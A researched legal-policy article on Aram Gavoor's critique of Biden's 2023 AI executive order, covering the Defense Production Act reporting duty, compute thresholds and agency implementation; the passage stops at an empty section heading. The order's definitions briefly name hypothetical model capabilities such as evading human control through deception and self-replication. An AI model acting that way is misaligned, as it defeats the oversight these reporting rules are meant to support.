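# Aram Gavoor on the Legal Basis of Biden's 2023 AI Executive Order

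## Who Aram Gavoor is and what the 2023 order did

Executive Order 14110 was the central US government policy on artificial intelligence (AI) from 30 October 2023, when President Joe Biden signed it, until 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked it. Congress had passed no general law regulating AI, so Biden relied on powers that older laws gave the president and federal agencies. Whether those laws could support so much new policy is a question of administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how courts review their actions.

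Aram Gavoor, an administrative law scholar at George Washington University (GW), published a two-page assessment of that question nine days after the signing. He thought AI needed some regulation, but that this order was at the far edge of what existing statutes allow.

### Gavoor's career and earlier work on AI

Gavoor is associate dean for academic affairs at GW's law school. According to his faculty biography, *Aram A. Gavoor*, he taught administrative law, national security law, constitutional law and federal courts for years and now teaches an administrative law clinic he founded. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the dispute over a citizenship question in the census, the Supreme Court cited work he had co-written.

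He had also reviewed regulations and argued the government's side in court before he wrote about agencies using old statutes for new purposes. He was senior counsel for national security in the Justice Department's Civil Division, which represents federal agencies in court. He was also counselor to the head of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews significant regulations before agencies issue them. GW Law credits him with more than a dozen prominent public law cases before a majority of the federal courts of appeals.

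Gavoor's interest in AI predates the order. In *A Structural Solution to Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Bias in Administrative Agencies* (2021), he and Raffi Teperdjian argued that federal agencies were adopting AI for decisions, rulemaking and grants without any structure to hold them accountable for biased results. They wanted the White House's regulatory review office, where Gavoor served, and its Office of Science and Technology Policy to lead. Evidently he did not object in principle to the White House steering federal AI policy, at least for the government's own use of AI.

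In September and October 2024, while Biden's order was in force, Gavoor was on a team that led AI training for thousands of federal policymakers and senior leaders, according to George Washington University's *White House Directs Government Agencies to Increase Use of AI* (2024).

### What an executive order can and cannot do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presentation by Rik Sehgal, a lawyer in the Vermont legislature's Office of Legislative Counsel, describes it as a unilateral order that may tell agencies and officials how to carry out policy. An executive order needs only the president's signature, while a statute needs a majority in both houses of Congress and then either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override a veto.

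A president can write anything into an order, as Sehgal points out, but the order survives a court challenge only if it is a constitutional use of the president's authority. The classic case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave him the power.

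Suppose Congress has authorized an agency to collect information from manufacturers. The president can tell the agency to use that power on a new industry, and if the statute covers that industry, its companies must answer. Their obligation comes from the statute, so the president's instruction cannot oblige companies to answer if the statute does not cover them. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *A Closer Look at Federal Policy on AI* describes an executive order as a tool that "cannot create any new laws," meaning that the president directs agencies to priorities already within their jurisdiction.

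According to the same guide, such orders address cabinet-level agencies. Congress set up independent regulatory agencies, such as the Federal Communications Commission, to work at some distance from the president, and presidents have traditionally asked them to act rather than ordered them to.

An order is also easy to undo. A later president can revoke it with a signature, and Sehgal notes that most presidents revoke some of their predecessors' orders. A court can also strike it down, and Congress can pass a law that contradicts it, although the sitting president would normally have to sign that law.

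Biden's order contained the usual acknowledgment of these limits. Section 13 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) directed agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law" and subject to available funds, so no agency was instructed to exceed its statutes. Such a clause does little to prevent disputes when an agency acts, because the agency and the company it regulates can read the same statute very differently.

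### What was in the order

The order was about 20,000 words long by Gavoor's count. The Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it on 1 November 2023 as *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which takes up 36 pages.

Biden began the order with eight principles. AI should be safe and secure; the country should encourage innovation and competition; workers should share in the benefits; AI policy should advance equity and civil rights; consumers should keep their existing protections; people should keep their privacy and civil liberties; the government should manage its own use of AI well; and the United States should lead abroad. Principles like these bind nobody outside the government, but they show how much Biden wanted a single document to cover, from biological weapons to collective bargaining.

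Most of the remaining text consists of tasks with deadlines. The law firm Akin Gump, in *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, counted directives to more than twenty agencies, due between 30 and 365 days after the signing. A few examples from the order give the flavor:

- The Treasury had 150 days to publish a report on how financial institutions can manage cybersecurity risks from AI.
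- The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of labeling and detecting AI-generated content.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which belongs to the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured tests that try to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully.
- Several agencies had 45 days to start planning a "talent surge" to recruit AI specialists into government.

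To coordinate this work, Biden created a White House AI Council, chaired by his deputy chief of staff for policy, then Bruce Reed. A year later, the administration announced that agencies had completed every action due by then on schedule, more than one hundred in all (White House, *Key AI Accomplishments*, 2024). This is the administration's own account, and finishing a report on time is a modest test, but it suggests that agencies took the deadlines seriously.

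Very little of this tested the limits of presidential authority. A president does not need a special statute to ask the Treasury for a report. Neil Chilson (2024), a firm critic of the order, conceded to a House committee that many of the directives were "information gathering efforts or exhortations" to apply existing powers, and that the president had authority to issue them. He thought the order's legal basis was strongest where it dealt with the government's own use of AI.

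Biden went further in section 4.3, where he told senior officials to work toward making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, "through regulatory or other appropriate action". Each agency would have needed authority under its own statutes to do that. Biden excluded independent agencies from the order's definition of "agency", and in section 4.3 he only "encouraged" them to consider rules of their own.

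Section 4.2 bound private companies most directly. In it, Biden gave the commerce secretary 90 days to start requiring information from owners of very large computing clusters and from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", the order's term for broadly capable AI models that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health. His cited authority for this reporting duty was the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense. Although the instruction formally went to a cabinet member, it was in substance a demand on AI developers, and Chilson called it a misuse of the DPA.

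Section 4.2 also contained a plan for cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Biden invoked a different statute for this plan, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and the commerce secretary first had to propose regulations.

### Gavoor's statements on the order

Gavoor's public record on the order is small. It consists of four items, one of which predates the signing.

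- **May 2023.** An op-ed in *The Hill*, "A Tale of Two AI Futures". It cannot be a judgment on an order that Biden signed five months later, but Gavoor linked to it in November as an earlier statement of his views.
- **The week of the signing.** An interview with the *Washington Examiner*. Only two words of the article are direct quotation from Gavoor. The rest of what it attributes to him is the reporter's paraphrase.
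- **8 November 2023.** A commentary for GW's Regulatory Studies Center, *Structural Challenges Loom for Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2023). This is the main source for his views in his own words: an opening verdict, then six warnings of a paragraph each.
- **24 January 2025.** A podcast conversation with Kevin Frazier for the legal publication Lawfare, *Aram Gavoor on the Trump Administration's AI Pivot* (2025), which came out four days after Trump revoked the order. Software produced the transcript, and Lawfare warns that it may contain errors.

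GW's press office also offered him to reporters as an expert, a month before the signing in *GW Legal Expert on Potential AI Executive Order* (2023) and on the day of the signing in *Biden Administration Unveils Highly-Anticipated Executive Order on AI* (2023). Neither notice includes any of his opinions. He later recorded a second podcast with Frazier, the Federalist Society's *Making Sense of Recent White House AI Policy*, but its announced subject is AI policy in Trump's second term.

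In the commentary, Gavoor does not name the DPA or any other statute, and he does not single out section 4.2. He mentions "disclosure" and "red-teaming" requirements, which fits the reporting duty, but as part of a general list of burdens on the industry. He does name the DPA in the podcast, but while describing a different document, Trump's January 2025 order declaring an energy emergency. The commentary therefore does not show whether he thought the DPA was a good or bad basis for the reporting duty.

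### His overall verdict

Gavoor's commentary opens with his verdict that Biden had gone to the "outer bounds" of the powers in existing statutes, and had done so for the sake of a "muscular Democratic vision". He thought the order's politics mattered as well as its legal basis, because it might make AI a more partisan subject in Congress.

Taken literally, "outer bounds" means that the order was lawful but close to the legal limit. Gavoor did not write that Biden had exceeded his powers, as some other critics did. The columnist James Rogan, whom the Washington Examiner quoted in *Biden AI executive order spurs concerns of government's private sector regulation* (2023), considered it unconstitutional for agencies to use the order to regulate the private sector at all. Gavoor's position is milder and easier to defend, given how much of the order consisted of reports and guidelines. It is also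 harder to test, since he gave no example of a statute whose limits the order tested. The phrase fits the reporting duty and the plans for mandatory infrastructure rules reasonably well, but not the Treasury's report on cybersecurity.

Gavoor expected the order's requirements to hit the AI industry "like a battering ram" and to blunt innovation among the major companies. He accepted a little of this as necessary, because "a laissez faire approach likely won't work", but he objected to the amount, saying "this Executive Order is a lot." The six warnings that follow mostly concern practical matters, such as coordination and staffing, and end with the courts.

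By January 2025 his tone was more critical. He described Biden's AI policies to Frazier as "executive order based regulation" and expected removing them to give innovation "a shot in the arm", since companies could spend less of their investment on compliance. This is compatible with what he wrote in 2023, when he already thought the order was too heavy, but in his comments on the revocation he did not repeat his earlier remark that some regulation was necessary.

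Gavoor did not treat all of Biden's policy as a mistake. He told Frazier that Biden had built on a baseline from Trump's first term and then "shunted" it in a different direction. That baseline was Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020 and which Gavoor called "still a good EO". It covers the government's own use of AI, which was also the subject of Gavoor's 2021 article. He contrasted this approach with using AI policy to pursue "other social ends" or to "regulate general computing", which suggests that he objected less to presidents directing agencies than to the extra purposes Biden had added.

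## The duty to report on large AI models and the Defense Production Act

Gavoor's only recorded comment on a specific statute behind the order was about the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden used as the basis for the reporting duty in section 4.2. He cautioned the White House about how it implemented that duty. Whether his concern was justified depends on what section 4.2 required and what the act allows a president to require.

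### Who had to report, and what

The commerce secretary had until 28 January 2024 to start requiring reports from companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" potential dual-use foundation models. A company could therefore owe a report before it had trained anything. Under the White House text, it had to keep the government informed, "on an ongoing basis", about:

- **Training.** Any current or planned work to train or produce such a model, and the physical and digital security around that work.
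- **Model weights.** Who owned and held them, and how the company protected them. Weights are the numbers that determine a model's output, so a thief who copies them has the model.
- **Red-teaming.** Results of tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the steps the company had taken to make the model safer.

Until that guidance existed, companies had to hand over the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself.

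Critics sometimes overstated the reporting duty. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified at the hearing published as the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) that developers had to submit to "government-run red teaming". Section 4.2 contains no such requirement. It is less clear whether companies would have had to run their own tests once the guidance came out, though twenty state attorneys general thought they would. Biden did not require a license to train a model, and Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department no power to stop a training run.

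Any company, organization or individual that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

### The thresholds

Under Biden's order, a dual-use foundation model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk, such as helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction or evading human control through deception. A model with those abilities counted even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

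A developer can't be sure in advance that a planned model will have such abilities. Biden therefore told the commerce secretary to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and he supplied interim ones based on computing power:

| Subject of the report | Interim threshold |
|---|---|
| AI model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| AI model trained mainly on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training |
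| Computing cluster | Theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, with the machines in one data center on a network faster than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation here is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The model thresholds count all the steps in training, while the cluster threshold is a speed. Dividing one by the other gives the time a threshold cluster needs to train a threshold model:

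10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

Real clusters don't sustain their theoretical speed. At 40 percent of it, the same training run would take about 29 days. A cluster a tenth as fast as the threshold would not be reportable, yet at full speed it could train a reportable model in about 116 days, so a developer could have to report a model without having to report the cluster that trained it. The biological threshold was far lower, and a cluster at the reporting threshold would reach it in less than 17 minutes at full speed.

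### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the DPA during the Korean War, with seven titles. In 1953 it let four of them expire, including the powers to requisition property and to control prices and wages, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The surviving titles contain quite different powers, which Mehra (2025), in *Executive Orders on AI*, sets out:

- Under Title I, the president can make companies fill certain orders before all others.
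- Under Title III, the government can expand production with loans, loan guarantees and subsidies.
- Title VII is a collection of other powers, including the power to gather information in section 705.

Section 705 is the natural basis for a reporting duty. It lets the president obtain information from any person, "require such reports and the keeping of such records", and inspect books and property. These demands must be "necessary or appropriate", in the president's judgment, to the "enforcement or administration" of the act. The section also lets the president collect information for "industry studies assessing the capabilities of the United States industrial base" to support national defense. Anyone who willfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both.

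Much then depends on the meaning of "national defense", which Congress has repeatedly widened. In 1950 the term covered military and atomic energy operations. As Mehra recounts, Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and the protection of critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* points out that each addition gave presidents more purposes for using the act.

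### Gavoor's warning

Gavoor told the *Washington Examiner* that the White House would have to be "very careful" in implementing the policies on AI assessments. *Biden executive order on artificial intelligence faces enforcement obstacles* paraphrases him as saying that the Defense Production Act has certain parameters, and that the order's wide application could exceed them and expose the order to legal challenges.

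Gavoor's warning is conditional and concerns implementation, and he did not call the reporting duty illegal. The article does not specify which parameters he had in mind.

The Washington Examiner described the DPA only as a law for making companies prioritize government orders. That power has little to do with safety tests, so a reader who knew only this description would find the reporting duty much stranger than it was. Biden added to the confusion by citing the DPA as a whole in the order, without naming a section.

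### Whether the reports served the act's purposes

Mehra, then a law student at Yale writing for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, made the most detailed textual case against the duty. She accepts that the language of section 705 is broad and that Biden "plausibly" drew on it, but argues that he could use it only to administer the rest of the act, which she reads as ensuring that critical goods and services are available for defense. Reports about ethical development or algorithmic bias don't serve that purpose.

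In *Government Overreach in the Presidential Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, Chilson (2024) reached the same conclusion from the act's declaration of policy. He argued that the DPA addresses only threats to "the ability of the domestic industrial base to supply materials and services" for defense and disaster recovery. The United States had no shortage of AI, and Biden had written that AI was advancing rapidly. Reporting requirements would add to the cost of building the largest models, so Chilson thought that if they affected production at all, they would discourage it.

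Part of the answer is in the order's text. Section 4.2 describes the purpose of the reports in terms of supply, as ensuring the "continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model also refers to risks to "national economic security" and "national public health or safety". Both phrases appear in the DPA's definition of critical infrastructure, so it seems likely that the drafters consulted the statute.

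This especially weakens Mehra's argument. She quotes passages on fraud, discrimination and the labeling of AI content to show that the reports served vague social goals, but these passages come from the general statements at the start of the order. The interim tests in section 4.2 concern biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, which are much closer to national defense as most people understand it.

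Chilson's point about production is true but weaker than it seems. Congress expressly allowed industry studies, and a survey of shipyards doesn't build any ships either. The government collects the information to decide whether to do something later.

The critics have a stronger argument about what the government would do with the answers. Chilson noted that officials mostly use section 705 to assess the industrial base, which helps them decide where to spend Title III money. Biden announced no plan to buy, subsidize or prioritize AI models on the basis of the reports. Mehra suspected that the reports would really be used to inform future regulation. She argued that a court should look for a clear "nexus" between the president's demand and the purposes of the statute, a test she took from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a federal appeals court decision about a different act.

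By that test, some parts of section 4.2 look safer than others. The location and capacity of large clusters are plainly facts about the industrial base. Requiring reports on the security of model weights is also fairly easy to justify, since theft by a foreign government would affect national defense. Red-teaming results are the hardest to justify. Officials might need them to judge whether the armed forces or a power company can rely on a model, but if they used them to decide which commercial products were safe enough for the public, they would be using a defense statute to do a regulator's job. Section 4.2 allows either use, so Gavoor's advice to implement it carefully is apt.

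In her proposals for Trump, Mehra says courts would probably defer to an order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities to guard against foreign adversaries, and she gives the DPA as one possible basis for it. So even she does not think AI companies are beyond the reach of section 705. She objects to Biden's purposes and to the breadth of what he asked for.

### Emergencies, precedent and the role of Congress

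Chilson also called the DPA an emergency power and said there was no emergency. Representative Nancy Mace, the Republican who chaired the March 2024 hearing, added that AI would not go away, so the new powers had no natural end. But the act is not confined to emergencies. A passage that Mehra quotes refers to defense requirements "during peacetime, graduated mobilization, and national emergency", and the part of section 705 she relies on has no emergency condition.

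A member of the House Oversight Committee asked witnesses whether any government had used the DPA to extract information from companies instead of encouraging production. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, knew of no case, and Chilson knew of none before Biden's order. But there were earlier cases, because the industrial base assessments mentioned in Chilson's own written testimony extract information from companies. Chilson's narrower claim, that no president had used the act to make a product safer or more limited, is a better objection. It shows that Biden's use was new, though a new use can still be lawful.

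Chilson's remaining argument was that the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress, which was considering many AI bills, so the president could not act first. Gerald Connolly, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, replied that Congress would not pass any of them and that its failure to act obliged the president to step in. Neither point settles the legal question, because pending bills don't narrow a statute already in force and congressional inaction doesn't give the president new powers. Mehra thought courts might also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for matters of vast significance.

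The order's defenders at the hearing said little about the statute's wording. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, told the House Oversight Committee that the DPA covered only specific parts of the order and that Biden had invoked it because Congress had set no rules. She considered the reports a form of accountability for high-stakes systems and saw AI as a matter of national security. These are reasonable grounds for wanting the information, but they don't show that section 705 entitled Biden to it.

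Members also had practical concerns about security and enforcement. Mace cited a warning from John Villasenor, also of Brookings, that a government list of the most powerful computing clusters would give foreign hackers a list of targets, and noted that hackers had recently broken into the commerce secretary's email. William Timmons, a Republican, asked whether executives could go to jail for not reporting. Turner Lee answered that enforcement needed clarification, and Thierer said that the attorneys general had asked the Commerce Department similar questions and gotten no answers.

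### What happened to the reporting duty

Chilson told the House Oversight Committee he had heard that some companies received government requests in mid-December 2023, before the deadline. This puzzled him because people generally understood that no existing model had crossed the threshold. He guessed that the phrase "intent to develop" might explain the requests. On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the DPA to compel developers of the most powerful AI systems to report to the Commerce Department, including on their safety tests.

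The department did not propose a standing rule until September 2024, when its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs its industrial base surveys, proposed that companies report every quarter. The proposal kept the thresholds of 10^26 operations for models and 10^20 operations per second for clusters, but raised the networking speed for clusters from 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau relied on section 705 and presented the reports as a way to learn whether the defense industry could obtain enough reliable and secure AI. This was a better legal argument than any in the order, and it brought the duty closer to the ordinary use of the act.

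The bureau had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the order. No company is known to have sued over the reporting duty, so no court decided whether Biden had exceeded the DPA's limits. The lack of a lawsuit is weak evidence that the duty was lawful. The duty affected few companies, and several of those most likely to be affected, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. They may have thought suing was not worth the trouble.

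### The act in 2026

Trump's revocation of Biden's order did not change the DPA, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to invoke the act against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The threat was part of an ultimatum that Grantham-Philips (2026) covered for the Associated Press in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon's demand to use a product on its own terms would rest on a different power in the act than Biden's demand for information about products, so a ruling on one would not necessarily decide the other.

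Most of those powers are temporary. Congress has reauthorized the DPA at least 53 times, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, but let it lapse in October and November 2025. It then extended the act to 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025) and later to 30 September (updated version, 2026). A few provisions never expire, but section 705 is not one of them.

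The latest extension of the Defense Production Act, in a stopgap funding law, moved its expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to the bill text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported that the stopgap became law in early September. As of 5 December 2026, the act was six days from expiring. A separate bill, described in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, would amend the act and extend it by five years.

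## The tasks given to agencies and the difficulties Gavoor foresaw

The reporting duty was a small part of the order. *By the Numbers* (2023), an analysis from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, lists 150 requirements and more than 50 federal bodies with lead responsibility for them. About 72 percent of the requirements had deadlines.

Five of Gavoor's six warnings are about the work the order assigned to agencies. He doubted that the White House could keep control of that work, and he expected it to burden AI companies heavily. He gave almost no examples, so most of the evidence for or against his warnings must come from the order's text and from what agencies did before Trump revoked it.

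### Four of the tasks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had until 26 July 2024 to write guidance for developers on managing the risks of generative AI, secure software and red-teaming. No agency was responsible for making companies follow it. The red-teaming guidance mattered most because the reporting duty depended on it. According to Stanford HAI's line-by-line tracker, NIST had published drafts on generative AI risks and secure software by the end of April 2024.

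The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had 150 days to write rules for the government's own use of AI. Biden wanted every agency to have a chief AI officer and to follow minimum safeguards wherever its AI affects people's rights or safety. These safeguards included checking data quality, telling people that AI is in use and letting them appeal a bad decision to a human. OMB issued the rules on 28 March 2024, the 150th day, and they were binding only on agencies.

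Watermarking means embedding information in AI output so that people can identify where it came from. Biden's order gave the Commerce Department 240 days to report on existing methods and another 180 days to write guidance. OMB then had 180 days to tell agencies how to label their own content. If each step had taken all the time allowed, the last would have fallen on 21 June 2025, five months after the order's revocation.

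The fourth task was hiring. Stanford HAI counted 21 requirements about recruiting and keeping AI staff in government, more than on any other subject.

### What Biden ordered and what he encouraged

Biden gave cabinet departments orders but only encouraged independent agencies, in one case within the same sentence:

| Addressee | Wording | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary of Housing and Urban Development | "shall" | Guidance on discrimination by tenant-screening software |
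| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | "is encouraged to" | Guidance on the same subject |
| Federal Trade Commission | "is encouraged to consider" | Using its existing powers to keep AI markets fair |
| Federal Communications Commission | "is encouraged to consider" | AI's effects on networks, including robocalls |
| Secretary of State | "shall" "consider" | New rules on visas for exchange visitors |

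Dougall and Ostrowski, in *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), wrote that Biden instructed the Federal Trade Commission to use its rulemaking power, but he only encouraged it to consider doing so. Even an instruction with the word "shall" could require little, since the secretary of state could comply by considering new visa rules and deciding against them.

Gavoor wrote that the order "features significant action by independent agencies". This overstates what the order's text contains, but it was a reasonable forecast of what regulators sympathetic to Biden might choose to do.

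### Coordination from the White House

Gavoor thought it would be "exceptionally difficult" to coordinate so much policy from the White House, even with Bruce Reed, whom he called capable, in charge. He expected agencies to lead most of the work with little oversight.

Agencies finished more of their tasks than the difficulties Gavoor foresaw might suggest. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, checked 13 requirements on management and hiring that were due by the end of March 2024. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists all 13 as fully implemented. But the sample was favorable, because GAO chose tasks with clear deliverables, and they belonged to White House offices and the central agencies for personnel and purchasing, where coordination should be easiest.

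GAO's audit also casts some doubt on the administration's claim that agencies met every deadline. Biden had given the General Services Administration 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to issue a framework for speeding up security approval of AI products. GAO dates the final version to 27 June, five months after the deadline.

The White House reported that agencies had completed all 21 requirements due within 90 days. Using public evidence, Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) confirmed 11 as fully implemented, found progress on eight and could not verify the other two. At 180 days, Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI* could confirm 49 of 69. Agencies may well have finished some of the rest. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, had good reason not to publish its assessments of how AI could endanger critical infrastructure. The Department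 of Transportation had less reason to keep a new working group secret, but Stanford HAI found no evidence of it beyond the White House's fact sheet.

These results are still good compared with those of earlier AI policy. In 2022, Stanford HAI could verify the implementation of less than 40 percent of the requirements in two of Trump's AI orders and a related statute. Henshall's *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (2023) quotes a possible explanation from Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists. He thought Trump's 2019 order had suffered from a lack of support among senior officials, while Biden's had "buy-in from the very top".

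Gavoor seems more accurate about the agencies further from the White House. OMB's rules required each agency to publish a plan for complying with them. Of the 24 major agencies, 19 did so by the deadline, but only three of 11 other large agencies did, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025). Of the 42 agencies that filed a plan, 25 mentioned internal guidance on generative AI, but only nine explained how their safeguards would work. So the White House could get agencies to produce documents on time, or nearly, but had less control over what was in them.

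### The "battering ram"

In his second warning, Gavoor objected to the combined weight of compliance, disclosure, red-teaming and enforcement requirements.

Mark MacCarthy had almost the opposite complaint. In Brookings' *Will the White House AI Executive Order deliver on its promises?*, he objected that Biden had told "agency after agency" to develop voluntary standards and best practices. Outside national security, he found "pretty slim pickings" in new requirements for companies. For example, he noted that private companies were free to ignore the government's watermarking standards.

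MacCarthy's description fits the following 15 months better. The reporting duty took effect, but Biden had set its threshold above every existing model. Henshall cites an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about a fifth of the computing power needed to trigger the duty. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a White House briefing, said an official explained that the administration meant to exempt current models and cover the next generation. The Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies in January 2024 but had not finalized it by June, when Stanford HAI last updated its tracker.

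But the computing power used to train AI models had been doubling about every six months, and at that pace a fivefold gap would close in roughly 14 months, almost the whole life of the order. The plan to make safety guidelines mandatory in critical infrastructure was also slow. The guidelines were due after 180 days, and officials then had 240 days to take steps toward making them mandatory. If the guidelines came out on their due date, that second period ended on 23 December 2024, four weeks before the revocation.

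Some directives could also affect companies without a new regulation. Cameron Kerry, another contributor to the Brookings collection, expected the order's effects to reach federal contractors, research grantees and operators of critical infrastructure. For example, Biden told agencies that fund life-sciences research to require, as a condition of funding, that grantees buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences.

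Gavoor's image fits what the order might have become better than what it was in its first 15 months. Trump revoked the order before most of its binding phase began, so it is unknown whether that phase would have slowed the big AI companies.

### Incumbents and newcomers

Gavoor also thought the order would protect the companies already ahead. He wrote that the administration had designed it partly with their input, while newer companies "did not have a seat at the table" and would face a much higher barrier to entry. He expected this to inflame allegations of industry capture, in which a regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. He thought the White House was betting that newcomers would still find it worthwhile to invest in the United States.

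The argument has a sound economic basis. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a compliance lawyer takes up a far larger share of the budget at a company with 20 employees than at one with 20,000. Established AI companies also already had safety teams and test results.

The reporting duty did not fall on ordinary startups, and a newcomer without a testing program would at first have had no test results to report. The duty could still have burdened a well-funded newcomer planning a very large model, because it might have had to report before it had anything to sell. In Henshall's article, Kaushik raised a related concern that companies might deliberately keep their training runs under the threshold.

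Biden also included measures to help smaller organizations, although some were tiny. He told the Small Business Administration to prioritize AI when awarding up to $2 million in bonus prizes for business accelerators. The National Science Foundation's pilot program, launched with 10 other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government, was more substantial. It was designed to give researchers access to computing power and data. Because it was mainly for research, it did little for startups competing with OpenAI.

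Courtney Radsch agreed with Gavoor that the largest companies benefited from the order, but for a different reason. In the Brookings collection, she argued that Biden had done too little about their advantages in data, chips and cloud computing, and had given the Federal Trade Commission "relatively short shrift". If she was right, newcomers needed more regulation of their rivals. Of Gavoor's five warnings, the one about large companies benefiting has the least support in the order's text, since the main duty on AI developers left out nearly all small companies.

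### Regulatory crossfire

Gavoor's fourth concern was "regulatory crossfire", in which departments and independent agencies would claim authority over the same conduct. He thought agencies only occasionally settle such conflicts among themselves. If the White House could oversee just part of the work, he wanted it to focus on keeping agencies "in their respective lanes".

The directive on tenant screening illustrates the risk. Biden told the housing department, and encouraged the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, to issue guidance on the same software. A company selling it would have needed to follow both agencies' views on the Fair Housing Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Congress, not Biden, created this overlap by passing several statutes that apply to the same business.

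Biden's order did provide for coordination. The White House AI Council had 28 named members besides its chair, and the Justice Department had to bring together the heads of federal civil rights offices within 90 days. But these arrangements were weakest for independent agencies, where Gavoor most wanted control. The council's chair could invite them to take part, but the order gave him no power to settle a dispute between one of them and a cabinet department.

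GAO and Stanford HAI checked whether agencies had finished their tasks, not whether such disputes arose, so the high completion rates they reported don't show that the results were consistent. Much of the agencies' output was guidance, which probably reduced the danger. Two conflicting guidance documents can confuse a company, but unlike two binding rules, they can't impose contradictory legal duties on it.

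Aaron Klein, also writing for Brookings, was concerned that the order neglected finance. He was surprised that Biden had asked so little of the Treasury and had not named the banking regulators.

### Too few experts

Gavoor also warned that the executive branch was "woefully lacking" in AI expertise. He wrote that new PhDs would generally prefer the $800,000 a year that only private companies could offer. Without many more experts, officials would struggle to tell whether companies were complying, and enforcement would more likely be arbitrary.

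The administration agreed with much of this. In *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), the AI and Tech Talent Task Force conceded that the government "cannot match private sector compensation" for technical jobs. Officials tried to make up for the lower pay with faster hiring and publicity. The Office of Personnel Management let agencies hire for AI jobs without the usual rating and ranking of candidates, and later issued guidance on how to classify and assess such jobs (OPM 2024). Interest was strong, and in the month after the signing, AI applications to the government's technology fellowships and similar programs rose by an average of 288 percent.

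Agencies and these programs hired far fewer people, at least 172 by the end of March 2024. By late July the total was over 200, according to Federal News Network's *White House says agencies hired 200 AI experts so far*. Hiring seems to have slowed, although both figures are minimums. The administration's goal was 500 by the end of September 2025. In April the task force had described these as 500 additional hires, but by July the administration was counting people it had already hired toward the goal. Agencies had also told the task force that they needed over 350 more people at the time. These figures exclude the Defense Department, which had separate plans to hire thousands.

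Not all of these people were the experts Gavoor had in mind, since the task force counted "AI and AI-enabling" roles, which included lawyers, product managers and recruiters. Stanford HAI found that 89 percent of the chief AI officers whom agencies had publicly named by October 2024 were officials who already had another main job, and only one agency had appointed somebody from outside government.

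Officials who have trouble identifying AI in their own agency are poorly placed to assess a company's red-teaming results, and an earlier GAO audit found such trouble. Of 20 agencies that had listed their uses of AI, 15 had given incomplete or inaccurate data, and two had included systems that they later decided were not AI.

Gavoor was therefore right about the shortage, and 200 hires across the government did not end it. His prediction of arbitrary enforcement is harder to test because agencies had few new rules to enforce. Even the reporting duty offers little evidence. According to Stanford HAI's tracker, the Commerce Department had not disclosed as of May 2024 which companies had to comply, so outsiders could not judge whether it was treating them alike.

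## Courts, Congress and how long the order could last

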